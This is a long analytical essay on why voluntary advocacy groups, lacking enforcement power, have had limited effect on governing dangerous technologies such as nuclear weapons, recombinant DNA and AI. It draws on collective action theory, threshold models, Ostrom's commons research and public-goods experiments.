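# Why voluntary advocacy groups have had limited effect on the governance of dangerous technologies

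## The groups, their powers and how their effect is measured

Since 1945 scientists, engineers and members of the public have formed organisations to restrain technologies they consider dangerous, first nuclear weapons, later genetic engineering and landmines, and most recently artificial intelligence. These organisations are advocacy groups, which people join or fund by choice to change what governments, companies or a profession do. Nearly all of them lack enforcement power, which is the ability to detect a breach of a rule and punish whoever committed it. They can write and publish a rule and urge others to follow it, but if a company ignores the rule, any punishment has to come from a legislature, a court, a research funder, an insurer or a large customer. Punishment from these sources is outside enforcement, and how much a group can achieve without it is an open question.

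There are theoretical reasons to expect voluntary advocacy groups to have limited effect, mainly free riding (benefiting from other people's restraint without exercising any) and the need for a critical mass of participants before others find it worthwhile to join. But the claim that their effect has been limited can't be tested until it is clear which groups it covers, what they are able to do, and what would count as an effect.

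### Kinds of group

A professional society brings together the practitioners of a discipline. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society, publishes journals, runs conferences and has a code of ethics for its members. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, observes that the codes of professional bodies mostly cover conduct within the discipline, such as plagiarism, discrimination and consent from research participants, and give much less space to how the discipline's products might affect the rest of the world.

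Scientists' groups exist because of that wider concern. The Union of Concerned Scientists began in 1969 in opposition to the Vietnam War and later took up nuclear weapons, nuclear power and climate change. Its network of supporters reached 26,000 after the American election of 2016, according to *Pathways for diversifying and enhancing science advocacy* (Tormos-Aponte, Brown and colleagues, 2023). Campaign organisations, such as Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, accept anyone who shares their aim and rely more on numbers than on expertise.

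A coalition joins separate organisations behind a shared demand, while each keeps its own members, money and priorities. The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a recent example. Political scientists also describe a looser arrangement, the advocacy network. Keck and Sikkink, quoted in a Carnegie Endowment seminar report, define it as non-state actors bound together by shared values, a common discourse and "dense exchanges of information and services".

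Industry associations have companies as members. One example is the Oil Companies International Maritime Forum, which lobbies on the shipping of oil. These associations are relevant here because they often oppose the campaigners and sometimes write the voluntary codes that campaigners then have to judge. Voluntary codes are rules or promises that members choose to adopt and are not legally required to keep.

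### What a group can do without enforcement power

Seven means are open to a group that cannot compel anyone. Each depends on somebody outside the group's control.

| Means | Who has to act for it to bite |
|---|---|
| Expert information | Officials or legislators who need the knowledge and are willing to use it |
| Public pressure | Voters, customers or investors who care enough to change a vote or a purchase |
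| Naming offenders | An audience whose good opinion the offender needs, such as employers or regulators |
| Codes of conduct | Members who keep the code, or a funder, employer or insurer who makes it a condition |
| Election spending | Voters, and afterwards the candidate they elect |
| Lawsuits | A judge, applying law that already exists |
| Members' refusal to work | Enough skilled colleagues who also refuse, so that the employer cannot replace them |

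Decision makers want the information that groups provide. Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025), in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, gave questionnaires to twelve of them, including a senator who said that he could not consider all the important nuances of his work without interest groups. He said he checks their claims independently and asks each group who disagrees with it. If he finds a major objection that the group left out, he immediately discounts its view. This is one politician describing his own habits, so it proves little about legislatures in general, but it suggests that a group's access depends on a reputation for candour, which one misleading briefing could destroy.

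When private advice fails, experts tend to go public. Tormos-Aponte and colleagues describe how Einstein and other scientists did this over nuclear weapons after policymakers had ignored them. It did the scientists some harm, since many of their peers thought that campaigning compromised scientific objectivity. Groups can also try to influence elections. In the 2018 American congressional races, candidates with scientific or technical backgrounds were more likely to reach the general election if they had been endorsed by 314 PAC, a political committee that supports such candidates. This doesn't show that the endorsements helped, because the committee may simply have picked candidates who were already likely to win.

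A famous example of refusal to work came in 1974, when the biologist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Sundaram says that, as far as anyone can tell, scientists complied.

Tactics also become less effective with use. Teles and Schmitt (2011), in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, point out that flooding Congress with phone calls signalled mass support until everyone did it, and that strategic litigation became less effective after the 1970s as its targets built their own organisations and learned to push back. A tactic's past success is therefore weak evidence that it will work against an opponent who has seen it before.

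### A medical licence and a society membership

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, does have enforcement power. It had 410,566 doctors on its register in 2025. That year it assessed 13,465 concerns about doctors and closed 12,146 of them because they did not meet the legal threshold for a full investigation. At the final stage, independent tribunals heard 160 cases, suspended 68 doctors and struck off 48.

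Forty-eight is about one registered doctor in 8,500, but the penalty's rarity matters less than what it takes away. The GMC's *Licence to practise* guidance lists the work that only a licensed doctor may do, including any post in the National Health Service, writing prescriptions and signing death certificates. Practising without registration and a licence is illegal. Under the GMC's *Unregistered practice* guidance, the council may order the person to stop or pass the case to the police, and a conviction can bring a heavy fine and a criminal record. The judgment in *General Medical Council v Theodoropolous* records that even falsely presenting oneself as licensed is an offence under the Medical Act. Doctors may not be able to avoid the penalty by moving elsewhere. In February 2026 DC Health, the health department of Washington DC, suspended one doctor's licence and revoked another's because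 of action taken in neighbouring Maryland.

Computing has no equivalent. Under the ACM's enforcement procedures, a member who breaks the code of ethics may receive a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or from the society's publications, a suspension or, at worst, expulsion. After a hearing, three quarters of the society's governing council must vote for any penalty. This could seriously hurt an academic whose career depends on those conferences and journals, but a programmer at a company can give up membership and keep the same job.

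The society also detects few violations. It receives five to ten complaints a year under its code, and two to five of these fall within scope and come with enough evidence to investigate, according to a 2023 article in its magazine, Communications of the ACM. The article proposed a draft policy that would have let the society tell an offender's employer in serious cases. This would have added outside enforcement, because employers can dismiss people. But the society's lawyers warned that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant", so a group that names offenders risks being sued.

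Professions have long used codes to establish their status and to convince the public that they deserve to regulate themselves, as Anderson, Johnson and colleagues note in discussing an earlier version of the ACM code. These motives have little to do with punishment. Medicine's code has force because a statute backs it.

Regulators may also leave their legal powers unused, so campaigners can have a role even where a regulator exists. Public Citizen, an American campaign organisation, ranks state medical boards by how often they take serious disciplinary action against doctors. It cannot suspend doctors itself, but its ranking can embarrass boards that rarely use their power to do so.

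### Five levels of effect

Groups and their critics often talk past each other because they have different results in mind. Five are worth separating, in this order:

1. Attention: people who could act learn of the danger and discuss it.
2. A promise: a company, government or profession commits itself in public, with no legal obligation.
3. A binding rule: a legislature, regulator or treaty makes the commitment obligatory.
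4. Compliance: the people and firms whom the promise or rule covers change what they do.
5. Reduced danger: the harm becomes less likely or less severe.

In an invented case, a group of chemists suspects that an industrial coolant is poisoning groundwater. At first the group wins only attention, when its report leads the evening news for a week. Nine of the twelve manufacturers then promise to phase out the coolant within five years, but the other three take over the abandoned customers and total sales hardly change. The chemists next persuade parliament to ban the coolant, but the inspectorate has four staff for the whole country, so factories keep using it. When parliament pays for forty more inspectors, the factories stop, but they switch to a close chemical relative that is just as toxic and that the ban does not mention. The group has now succeeded at four of the five levels (attention,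 voluntary commitments, a binding rule and compliance), but the water is no safer.

A group can also skip a level. If the manufacturers' insurers had refused to cover sites that used the coolant, the factories might have changed their practice without a law.

In their introduction to a volume on cross-border human rights campaigns, Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito report that most Latin American states ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but Argentina took fifteen years to go beyond formal ratification, while Ecuador built an agency to coordinate its policies for children. They conclude that campaigners depend on capable states, even when they are fighting those states. Rules can also weaken after they pass. The American tax reform of 1986 looked momentous but was gradually undone, as Teles and Schmitt recall, whereas tradable permits for sulphur dioxide emissions survived strong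 early opposition.

### Why influence is hard to measure

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) adopts a definition under which a group has influence if its preferences about an outcome help to cause that outcome. Establishing that a group had influence would require knowing what would have happened if it had not acted, which nobody can observe.

Researchers put something observable in its place. Dür describes a method that Schneider and Baltz applied to fifteen European Commission proposals. They placed each group's ideal outcome on a scale, along with a national ministry's opening position and the country's final one, and computed

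influence = |ideal − opening position| − |ideal − final position|.

Suppose the chemists want a legal limit of 0 units of coolant in water, the ministry first proposes 80 and the country settles on 50. The group scores 80 − 50 = 30. If the minister had already decided on 50 because of a poisoned well, the group's influence was actually zero. If the manufacturers would otherwise have talked the ministry up to 95, the group's influence was 95 − 50 = 45, so the formula understates it and can make a group that prevented a worse outcome look as if it lost.

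*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ according to whether researchers take into account a reversion point, the baseline outcome that would hold if no decision passed. Methods that score only how close the result came to a group's wishes are also biased against anyone with extreme demands. Dür suspects that this is why one such assessment, of the 1992 climate convention, credited the United States with much less influence than Japan or the European Union. By these methods, a campaign for a total ban that ended in strict limits would look like a failure.

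Researchers who agree on the facts may still disagree about what counts as influence. The oil companies' forum opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution and wanted decisions moved to the international level. No fund was created, and the decisions were moved. The case study nevertheless concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür reasonably disagrees, arguing that a group that achieves its aims has been influential, however technical the matter.

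Participants' own accounts of influence are also unreliable. Groups exaggerate their influence to impress members and funders, or play it down to avoid provoking a counter-campaign, while officials like to insist that nobody influenced them. In European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain of the other's power. Teles and Schmitt compare two very large American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both had years of preparation, broad alliances and plenty of money. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the emissions cap never reached the Senate floor. They think the difference may have been "mainly a function of dumb luck", though advocates of health reform could still claim that their strategy had worked.

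The effect of advocacy is harder to measure for dangerous technologies than for ordinary lobbying, because the best result is that a harmful event does not occur. Berg later recalled that in the 1970s there were no concrete data showing that recombinant DNA posed a health risk, and none ruling it out. If scientists hold back and no epidemic follows, it is unclear whether their restraint prevented one or whether none would have happened anyway. Attention, the first level of effect, can also hide success at the fifth. Sikkink argues, in the volume that Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito introduce, that human rights campaigns taught people to notice and care about abuses, so that many now believe conditions have worsened when they have improved.

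### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have not agreed on a way around these problems. Vannoni (2026), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, counts tens of definitions of influence and as many methods of measuring it, though he sees the field converging on preference attainment, which compares outcomes with what groups wanted. Other kinds of evidence fill some of the gaps this comparison leaves.

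| Evidence | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | When restraint should hold or collapse, given stated motives | Whether real people and firms have those motives |
| Experiments | That a penalty or a larger group changes behaviour, other things equal | Whether the effect survives when billions of dollars are at stake |
| Data on voluntary codes | Whether signatories behave differently from others | Whether the code caused it, since better-behaved firms may be likelier to sign |
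| Historical case studies | The steps from a group's action to a decision | How typical the case is |
| Comparisons of campaigns | Which conditions accompany success | Which condition did the work, when cases are few |
| The recent record on AI | What groups did, and what legislatures and companies did next | Long-run compliance and reduced danger |

Case studies tend to understate influence, in Dür's view, because lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the evidence, which a strict researcher treats as a lack of influence. Case studies also cluster around bitter, well-publicised fights. Preference attainment tends to overstate influence, because a group may have wanted an outcome that would have happened anyway. Using both methods helps, but doesn't settle what to conclude when their results differ.

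Sampling can reduce the bias towards famous fights. In an American project that Dür recounts, researchers asked randomly chosen lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, many of them presumably obscure. Money weakly predicted success, and business did only slightly better than everyone else. But this method leaves out issues on which nobody needed to lobby. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), which surveyed interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, also covered groups that hardly lobbied. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they made little effort, and business groups also had an advantage on pandemic policy. These results rest on the leaders' own perceptions, which may be inaccurate. Still, if governments anticipate the wishes of large economic interests, campaign groups can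 do as well as business on the issues they contest yet be at a disadvantage on the issues nobody contests.

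## The theory of promises without penalties

An issue can go uncontested even when millions of people have a stake in it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why without assuming they are ignorant or apathetic. His explanation starts from the collective good, a benefit that reaches everyone in a group if it reaches anyone, because excluding people isn't feasible. A law against a dangerous product is a collective good. It protects people whether or not they helped win it, so each person would rather leave the work to others.

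Companies that could restrain themselves also face a collective action problem. They would all gain if they all held back, but each gains by not doing so. An advocacy group therefore has to overcome free riding among its own supporters before it can address free riding among the companies.

### Why large groups provide too little

Suppose a ban on a toxic solvent would be worth $100 million in all. One insurer would save $5 million in claims, and 950,000 residents would each gain health benefits worth $100. The campaign for the ban costs $2 million. A resident who gives $20 supplies one hundred-thousandth of the budget. If the gift raises the chance of success by the same fraction, it is worth a tenth of a cent to the resident. A self-interested resident would therefore keep the $20, even though the ban is worth fifty times the cost of the campaign.

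The insurer would come out $3 million ahead even if it paid for the entire campaign. In Olson's notation, a member has reason to provide the good alone if

F > C / V,

where F is the member's share of the group's gain, C is the total cost and V is the gain to the whole group. The insurer's share is 5%, and the cost is only 2% of the gain.

Olson calls a group with such a member "privileged". In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains enough to pay for the good alone, but the group is small enough that members notice whether others contribute, and it may or may not provide the good. The residents by themselves would be a "latent" group, in which no single contribution is noticeable. Latent groups also have to find members, bargain over who pays and hire staff before they achieve anything, and the costs of doing so grow with the group's size.

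Even privileged groups spend too little on campaigning. Another $1 million of campaigning might make the ban stricter and add $10 million to the total gain, but if the insurer would receive only $500,000 of that, it wouldn't spend the money. Meanwhile, the residents benefit from the insurer's campaign without paying for it. Olson called this tendency the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

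A latent group can act if it has selective incentives, which are rewards only for contributors or penalties only for non-contributors. The incentive must be worth more to each member than that member's share of the cost. Olson's examples include trade unions that could make membership compulsory and the American Medical Association. In his account, the association attracted doctors with its journal and its help against malpractice suits, and its lobbying was a by-product of these services. He added that members may stay in such an organisation even when they disagree with its policies. The ACM also offers publications and conferences, so its size is poor evidence of how many programmers support its ethical positions.

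Olson admitted that his theory fits economic interests better than moral ones. People who give to charity may be paying for a feeling of personal moral worth, but a theory that counts every such feeling as an incentive can't be shown to be wrong. He also allowed that a member of a large group might rationally work for a utopia, because a minute share of an infinite benefit could outweigh the sacrifice. Someone who thinks a technology could end civilisation can reason the same way about preventing it, which may partly explain why groups concerned with catastrophe exist. Most people don't hold that belief, and the theory implies that they will do only what takes little effort. Olson thought that voting or signing a petition takes so little effort that many people disregard it, though the same people won't pay dues. A petition with a hundred thousand signatures may therefore show very little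 willingness to make a sacrifice.

### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose a group gets past these obstacles and obtains a public promise from a company. A company that cares only about its own gains will keep the promise if

g ≤ pL,

where g is the gain from breaking it, p is the chance that someone detects the breach and L is the loss the company then suffers. Olson's rule that a penalty must exceed the member's share of the cost is a close relative, with detection taken for granted.

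A company might promise not to sell a new pesticide until outside laboratories have tested it. Selling a year early would bring in an extra $40 million. There is a 30% chance that an employee or a journalist would reveal the breach, which would cost the company $20 million in lost sales. The expected loss is 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, so on average the company gains $34 million by breaking its promise. Better monitoring would not remove the incentive to break it, because even certain exposure would cost only half of what the breach earns.

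If a regulator could instead withdraw a licence worth $500 million, the same 30% chance of detection would produce an expected loss of $150 million, and the company would wait for the tests. It would have reason to wait as long as the chance of detection stayed above 8%, where the expected loss equals the gain.

An advocacy group without enforcement power can still affect all three quantities. Investigators raise p and boycotts raise L, while customers who will pay more for a tested product lower g. Managers may also care about the danger itself, which makes a breach less attractive to them than it would be if they cared only about profit.

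The condition also makes kept promises harder to interpret. If g is zero or negative, the company would have behaved well without promising anything. A company that chooses its own promises has an incentive to choose ones like that, so a perfect record of compliance may mean that the promises didn't change its behavior.

### Who signs a code, and what they do next

With a voluntary code, companies decide whether to join as well as whether to comply. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) starts from the fact that outsiders often can't tell a careful company from a careless one, so an accident at one plant harms the reputation of the whole industry. This makes reputation a collective good and gives careful companies a reason to set up a code.

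The code also attracts companies with something to hide. Suppose membership costs $1 million a year. A clean company rarely faces lawsuits, so being able to tell a court that it followed the industry's code is worth only $200,000 a year to it, while a dirty company gains $5 million. If nobody screens applicants, the dirty company joins and the clean one stays away. Economists call this adverse selection. It reinforces itself, because clean companies may avoid a code that has become known for its bad members.

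Moral hazard arises after a company joins. The company may sign in good faith, find that membership shields it from blame, and then cut its safety budget because nobody checks. Lenox saw signs of both problems in Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code.

His remedy is to monitor members and expel those who fail to comply. But a member facing a penalty can leave, and competition law generally prevents companies from jointly punishing non-members. A member therefore can't lose more than the value of membership, which may be high if insurers or large customers require it and very low otherwise.

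Some companies will bear the cost of a code even when others free ride. Lenox suggests that the largest firms do so because they have the most to lose from their industry's bad reputation, which makes the industry a privileged group in Olson's sense. He also describes a model by Segerson and Dawson in which firms join as long as membership costs them less than the regulation that would follow if the code collapsed. In this model, the threat of regulation keeps firms in the code even though no regulator has acted. An advocacy group that welcomes a code and stops pressing for a law may therefore remove the threat that made companies sign.

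### When outsiders take over the work

Even if every signatory keeps its promise, the agreement may do little to reduce dangerous work if others can take over what the signatories gave up. Suppose ten laboratories each run ten hazardous experiments a year, and six agree to stop. If the other four carry on as before, the yearly total falls from 100 to 40. But if funders and customers move 90% of the abandoned work to those four, the total is 40 + 54 = 94. That is a reduction of 6%, which is the share of work the signatories gave up (60%) multiplied by the fraction that nobody replaced (10%).

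The danger may even increase. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident in the six careful laboratories that stopped, and a 2 in 1,000 chance in the other four. The expected number of accidents rises from 0.14 a year to about 0.19. With these figures, the moratorium reduces expected accidents only if less than half of the six laboratories' work moves to the other four.

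Olson described the same weakness in cartels. Companies that cut output to raise prices usually need everyone to take part, because a single holdout can expand until it captures the whole gain. He made an exception for a holdout whose costs rise steeply as it grows. This exception matters for dangerous technologies because outsiders who lack trained people, rare materials or permits can't expand quickly. A moratorium among scarce experts may therefore delay the work by several years, even if it eventually resumes elsewhere.

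Olson thought pledges would fail even if each party promised to act only if all the others did the same. If an agreement on restraint among rival companies needs every signature, each company can demand a bribe for its own. If it needs fewer, each can hope that the others will sign.

### Critical mass

Olson's residents have no more reason to contribute when their neighbours do. But other activities become safer or easier as more people join, so they depend on enough people going first. An engineer who is alone in refusing to work on a weapon may lose her job, but her employer can't easily dismiss five hundred who refuse together.

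Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. In his main example, a hundred people stand in a square, with thresholds running from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. The two of them are enough for the next, and eventually all hundred riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody joins after the first window breaks. The two crowds differ by only one person, but a reporter might describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

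*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) states that everyone joins if and only if, for every number L from 0 up to one less than the size of the group, more than L people have a threshold of L or lower. The altered crowd fails at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower. The paper also describes a group in which everybody's threshold is 1. All of them badly want to act and would follow a single example, but nobody goes first, so silence in a profession is weak evidence that its members are content.

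The spread of opinion can matter as much as its average. In another of Granovetter's examples, the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. When the thresholds are close together, almost nobody acts. As they spread out, the number of people who act rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, even though the average threshold hasn't changed. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* recounts that Thomas Schelling, whose work on segregation Granovetter adapted, had already found that one group may have several stable outcomes.

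Friendships can change whether a person acts. Suppose someone will act once half the crowd has, and 48 out of 100 people have done so. If 15 of her 20 friends in the crowd have acted and she gives friends double weight, she perceives 63 out of 120, which is over half, and joins. In Granovetter's simulations, however, friendships seldom lifted the stalled riot beyond ten people and often stopped the full riot at one, so they offer little support for campaigns that recruit through friends and colleagues.

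His original paper included no empirical tests, and its model may make crowds seem more fragile than they are, because everyone in it follows a threshold with perfect consistency. When Macy and Evtushenko let people in the model occasionally act too early or too late, stalled cascades could restart and outcomes became more predictable, especially in large groups. An advocacy group might therefore succeed because a few people acted on impulse, and mistakenly credit its strategy.

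Critical mass should be easier to reach among employees than among competing companies. Each engineer who refuses makes refusal safer for the next. But when a company leaves a market, the remaining companies can take its customers, so the gain from staying can grow as rivals withdraw. The exception is when so many companies have abandoned a practice that regulators and buyers begin to treat it as disreputable, which makes it riskier to be the last company to continue.

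### Governing without a state

The political economist Elinor Ostrom built the opposing case from fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In theory each user should have taken too much. Ostrom looked for specific rules that the successful systems shared and found none, so she turned to broader regularities. Ostrom, in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, gives an updated list, which comes to this:

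1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most of those affected can help to make and change the rules.
4. The people who monitor the users and the resource are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. There are quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
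7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, there are several layers of governance, one inside another.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed over a hundred studies that had applied Elinor Ostrom's principles. Two thirds of these confirmed that lasting systems met most of the principles and failed ones did not. In a dataset that grew to 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those run by farmers generally produced more rice, shared water more fairly and stayed in better repair than those run by the government. Research on 178 groups of forest users found denser forest where users did more monitoring. Communities that monitor well may be better organised in other ways too, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of monitoring, but they do show that users can govern themselves.

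Ostrom showed that enforcement power need not belong to a state, but her findings give less support to promises without penalties. The Nepali farmers she studied appoint monitors and punish people who break the rules. Lenox mentions New England lobster fishers who cut the buoys from the traps of anyone who overfishes, a punishment that companies couldn't lawfully imitate. Some of Ostrom's laboratory subjects did keep promises after only talking to each other, though they did best when they also chose their own penalties.

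Monitoring by outsiders can be too infrequent to replace this. Ostrom describes a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection as realistic for rural areas of developing countries. At that rate, the condition g ≤ pL requires a fine at least sixteen times the gain from cheating.

Repeated dealings can supply a penalty without any inspector or fine. Suppose two companies each gain $10 million a year from mutual restraint. Either could make a single gain of $40 million by breaking the agreement, after which the other would notice and never cooperate again. If a company values next year's money at 90% of this year's, the cooperation it would lose is worth $9 million + $8.1 million + $7.3 million and so on, which adds up to

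$10 million × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $90 million.

The company keeps its word. But if there is also an even chance each year that the relationship will end, perhaps because one company captures the market, the 0.9 becomes 0.45 and future cooperation is worth only about $8 million. The company then breaks its word and takes the $40 million.

Reputation allows people who weren't party to the original deal to penalise whoever breaks it. Lenox gives the example of the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, who ostracised merchants for violating their commercial code. This works only if future partners hear about the breach and have someone else to trade with.

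Ostrom's optimism had limits. "There are settings in which they will grab like mad," she said of resource users in an interview quoted in Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom’s revolutionary ideas halt climate change, improve people’s livelihoods* (2014). In her Nobel lecture, she said that the resources in good condition have users with a long-term interest who invest in monitoring and trust.

### Recruiting someone stronger

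A group that cannot impose penalties itself may influence someone who can. Keck and Sikkink gave the standard account in 1998, and it became known as the boomerang theory. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises the steps. Local activists who are blocked by their own government turn to international organisations, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on whoever caused the blockage.

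The Society Pages lists the four means in Keck and Sikkink's account as information, symbols, leverage and accountability. Information from witnesses raises the chance that a broken promise will be detected. Leverage raises the loss from breaking it, for instance when a foreign government makes aid or trade conditional on better conduct. Symbols, such as a photograph that stands for a whole conflict, help make a distant audience care. Accountability means holding a government to its earlier commitments, so even an unkept promise can be useful later, once campaigners find an ally who will insist on it.

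*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes an "inverse" version of the locally started campaign, in which international organisations start the campaign because they have met an obstacle at the international level. People tend to see a locally started campaign as representing local interests, and an international organisation that starts one has a weaker claim to represent them.

The stronger party has its own interests. Cutting off trade hurts the country that does it as well as the target, and other governments may benefit without taking part. A recruited government is therefore most likely to help when helping does it little harm or when it already wanted the same result. If it already wanted that result, it is hard to know how much the campaigners contributed.

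Within a country, elections can help groups that have not organised. In a 1971 appendix, Olson accepted Richard Wagner's point that politicians looking for votes may propose measures for such groups, so consumers can win a law without a consumers' lobby. Olson still thought that organised groups had a considerable advantage, but his concession weakens the inference that a group will lose politically because its members free ride. An advocacy group may only need to show a politician that a measure would win votes.

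### How a technological race compares

Developers racing to build a dangerous technology each expect a large reward for finishing first, while much of the harm from an accident or misuse would fall on other people. Such a race meets some of the conditions for restraint.

| Condition | Does a race meet it? |
|---|---|
| Few participants, who notice one another's conduct | Often at first, while the technology is expensive |
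| Breaches come to light | Sometimes: a large plant is harder to hide than a small laboratory or a piece of software |
| Exposure costs more than the breach earns | Rarely without outside enforcement, because the prize is large |
| Outsiders cannot take over the work | Only while skills or materials are scarce |
| Participants expect to keep dealing with one another | Less and less as the finish approaches |
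| People who would suffer the harm help to make the rules | Seldom |
| Participants may lawfully punish one another | Only within the limits of competition law |
| A stronger party is willing to intervene | Uncertain, since governments may want the technology themselves |

The small number of developers is the main advantage, but it helps less here than in a fishery. The fish may survive if four boats out of five respect the limit, but a single laboratory may be enough to start a pandemic even if the other four refuse to make the pathogen. The large potential reward is another disadvantage. Among 152 forests that Ostrom discusses, those most likely to regenerate had low commercial value as well as strong local enforcement.

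Developers would often suffer from a disaster too, which gives them some reason for caution. But each weighs only its own share of the harm, just as the insurer weighed only its own share of the benefits of the solvent ban. A developer may also believe that if it stopped, a less careful rival would cause the same disaster, and so see no benefit in stopping. When every developer believes this about the others, all of them can regard the race as dangerous and still continue.

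Some kinds of cooperation remain easy. Olson distinguished goods that a group can share with newcomers at little or no loss from goods that are fixed in amount, so that one member's gain is another's loss. Published safety research is mostly shareable, so a large developer may pay for it alone and lose little when rivals use it. Market share is fixed in amount, and a developer that slows down loses some of it to those that don't. We would therefore expect companies in a race to exchange safety findings and sign general principles well before any of them agrees to slow down.

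A licensing law changes several of the answers in the table because it raises the loss from a breach and applies to developers who never signed anything. This may be enough within one country, but developers abroad can still take over the work unless their own governments pass similar laws. Each government has the same reason to wait for the others that the companies had.

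## Experiments on penalties, group size and persuasion

The theory of free riding assumes that people and companies care mainly about their own gains. Experiments can test that assumption because the researcher decides who can punish whom, what participants stand to lose and what they know about the danger.

### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people forgo personal gain for a group's benefit when nobody can punish them. The study, published in the American Economic Review in 2000, used 112 students in Zurich. Students in groups of four each received 20 tokens, convertible into money, and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so a student who gave one lost 0.6 while the other three gained 1.2 between them. If all four gave everything, each earned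 32 tokens, but a student who kept everything while the others gave everything earned 44.

The students played ten rounds like this and ten with a second stage, in which they saw what each member had given and could buy punishment points to cut one another's earnings. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. The first two points cost a token each, and further points cost more. Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while the researchers reshuffled the others after every round.

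| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the stable groups, 53% of students gave nothing in the final round without punishment, and 82.5% of the same students gave everything in the final round with it. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and fell as soon as it ended. Even with punishment, two of the ten stable groups averaged under 14 tokens in the last round.

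Students paid to punish free riders even in the reshuffled groups, where strangers would get most of the benefit. A purely selfish student would never have paid to punish, because punishment is itself a collective good. Everyone benefits when a free rider reforms, but only the punisher pays. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders. This is encouraging for advocacy groups because it suggests that some people will make sacrifices to hold others to account even when, by Olson's reasoning, they would be better off not doing so.

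But the penalties were heavy. A student in a stable group who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. The student who earned 44 tokens by keeping everything would lose about 30 to such a penalty, after gaining only 12 by not contributing. Detection was also certain, because everyone saw every contribution. Few advocacy groups can impose such heavy penalties or make detection certain. The offenders also could not retaliate, because they never learned who had punished them, whereas a company knows which group has named it and can sue.

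### When everyone loses together

Some dangers would harm the people who create them, and this might take the place of a penalty. Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested the idea with thirty groups of six students, each of whom started with €40. Over ten rounds, each group had to pay €120, half its money, into a fund. If it fell short, its members risked losing everything they had kept. The chance of that loss was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the rest.

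Five of the ten groups facing a 90% chance of disaster reached the target, compared with one of those facing 50% and none of those facing 10%. The failures at 10% were sensible, because a student who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, against €20 for one who paid a fair share of a successful effort. At 90%, paying nothing left only €4 on average, but half the groups still failed. Convincing people that a disaster is likely therefore seems to help a good deal, but it doesn't guarantee that they will act together.

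The students in that experiment couldn't negotiate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg let 400 students in Magdeburg exchange nonbinding proposals and pledges. The students played in groups of ten, and each could buy up to twenty chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

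Buying fifteen chips cost a student €6. If the other nine had bought fifteen each, a student who stopped at ten saved €5 but lost €15, so keeping the promise left the student better off. For half of the groups, though, a spinning wheel set the threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought their chips. Each chip beyond the hundredth then reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Because a catastrophe cost each member €15, that reduction was worth €0.15 to the buyer, in addition to the €0.05 that every chip paid each member. A student who bought a chip for €1 therefore lost €0.80 on average, even though the chip was worth €2 to the ten members together.

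| What the group knew | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and size of loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Size of loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that didn't know the threshold proposed and pledged more than the groups that did, but bought about half as much. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed did so because one student in each bought far fewer. When it was unknown, about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. Students kept their pledges when breaking them would have hurt them. The difference is hard to attribute to character, because the students all came from the same university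 and made the same kind of promise.

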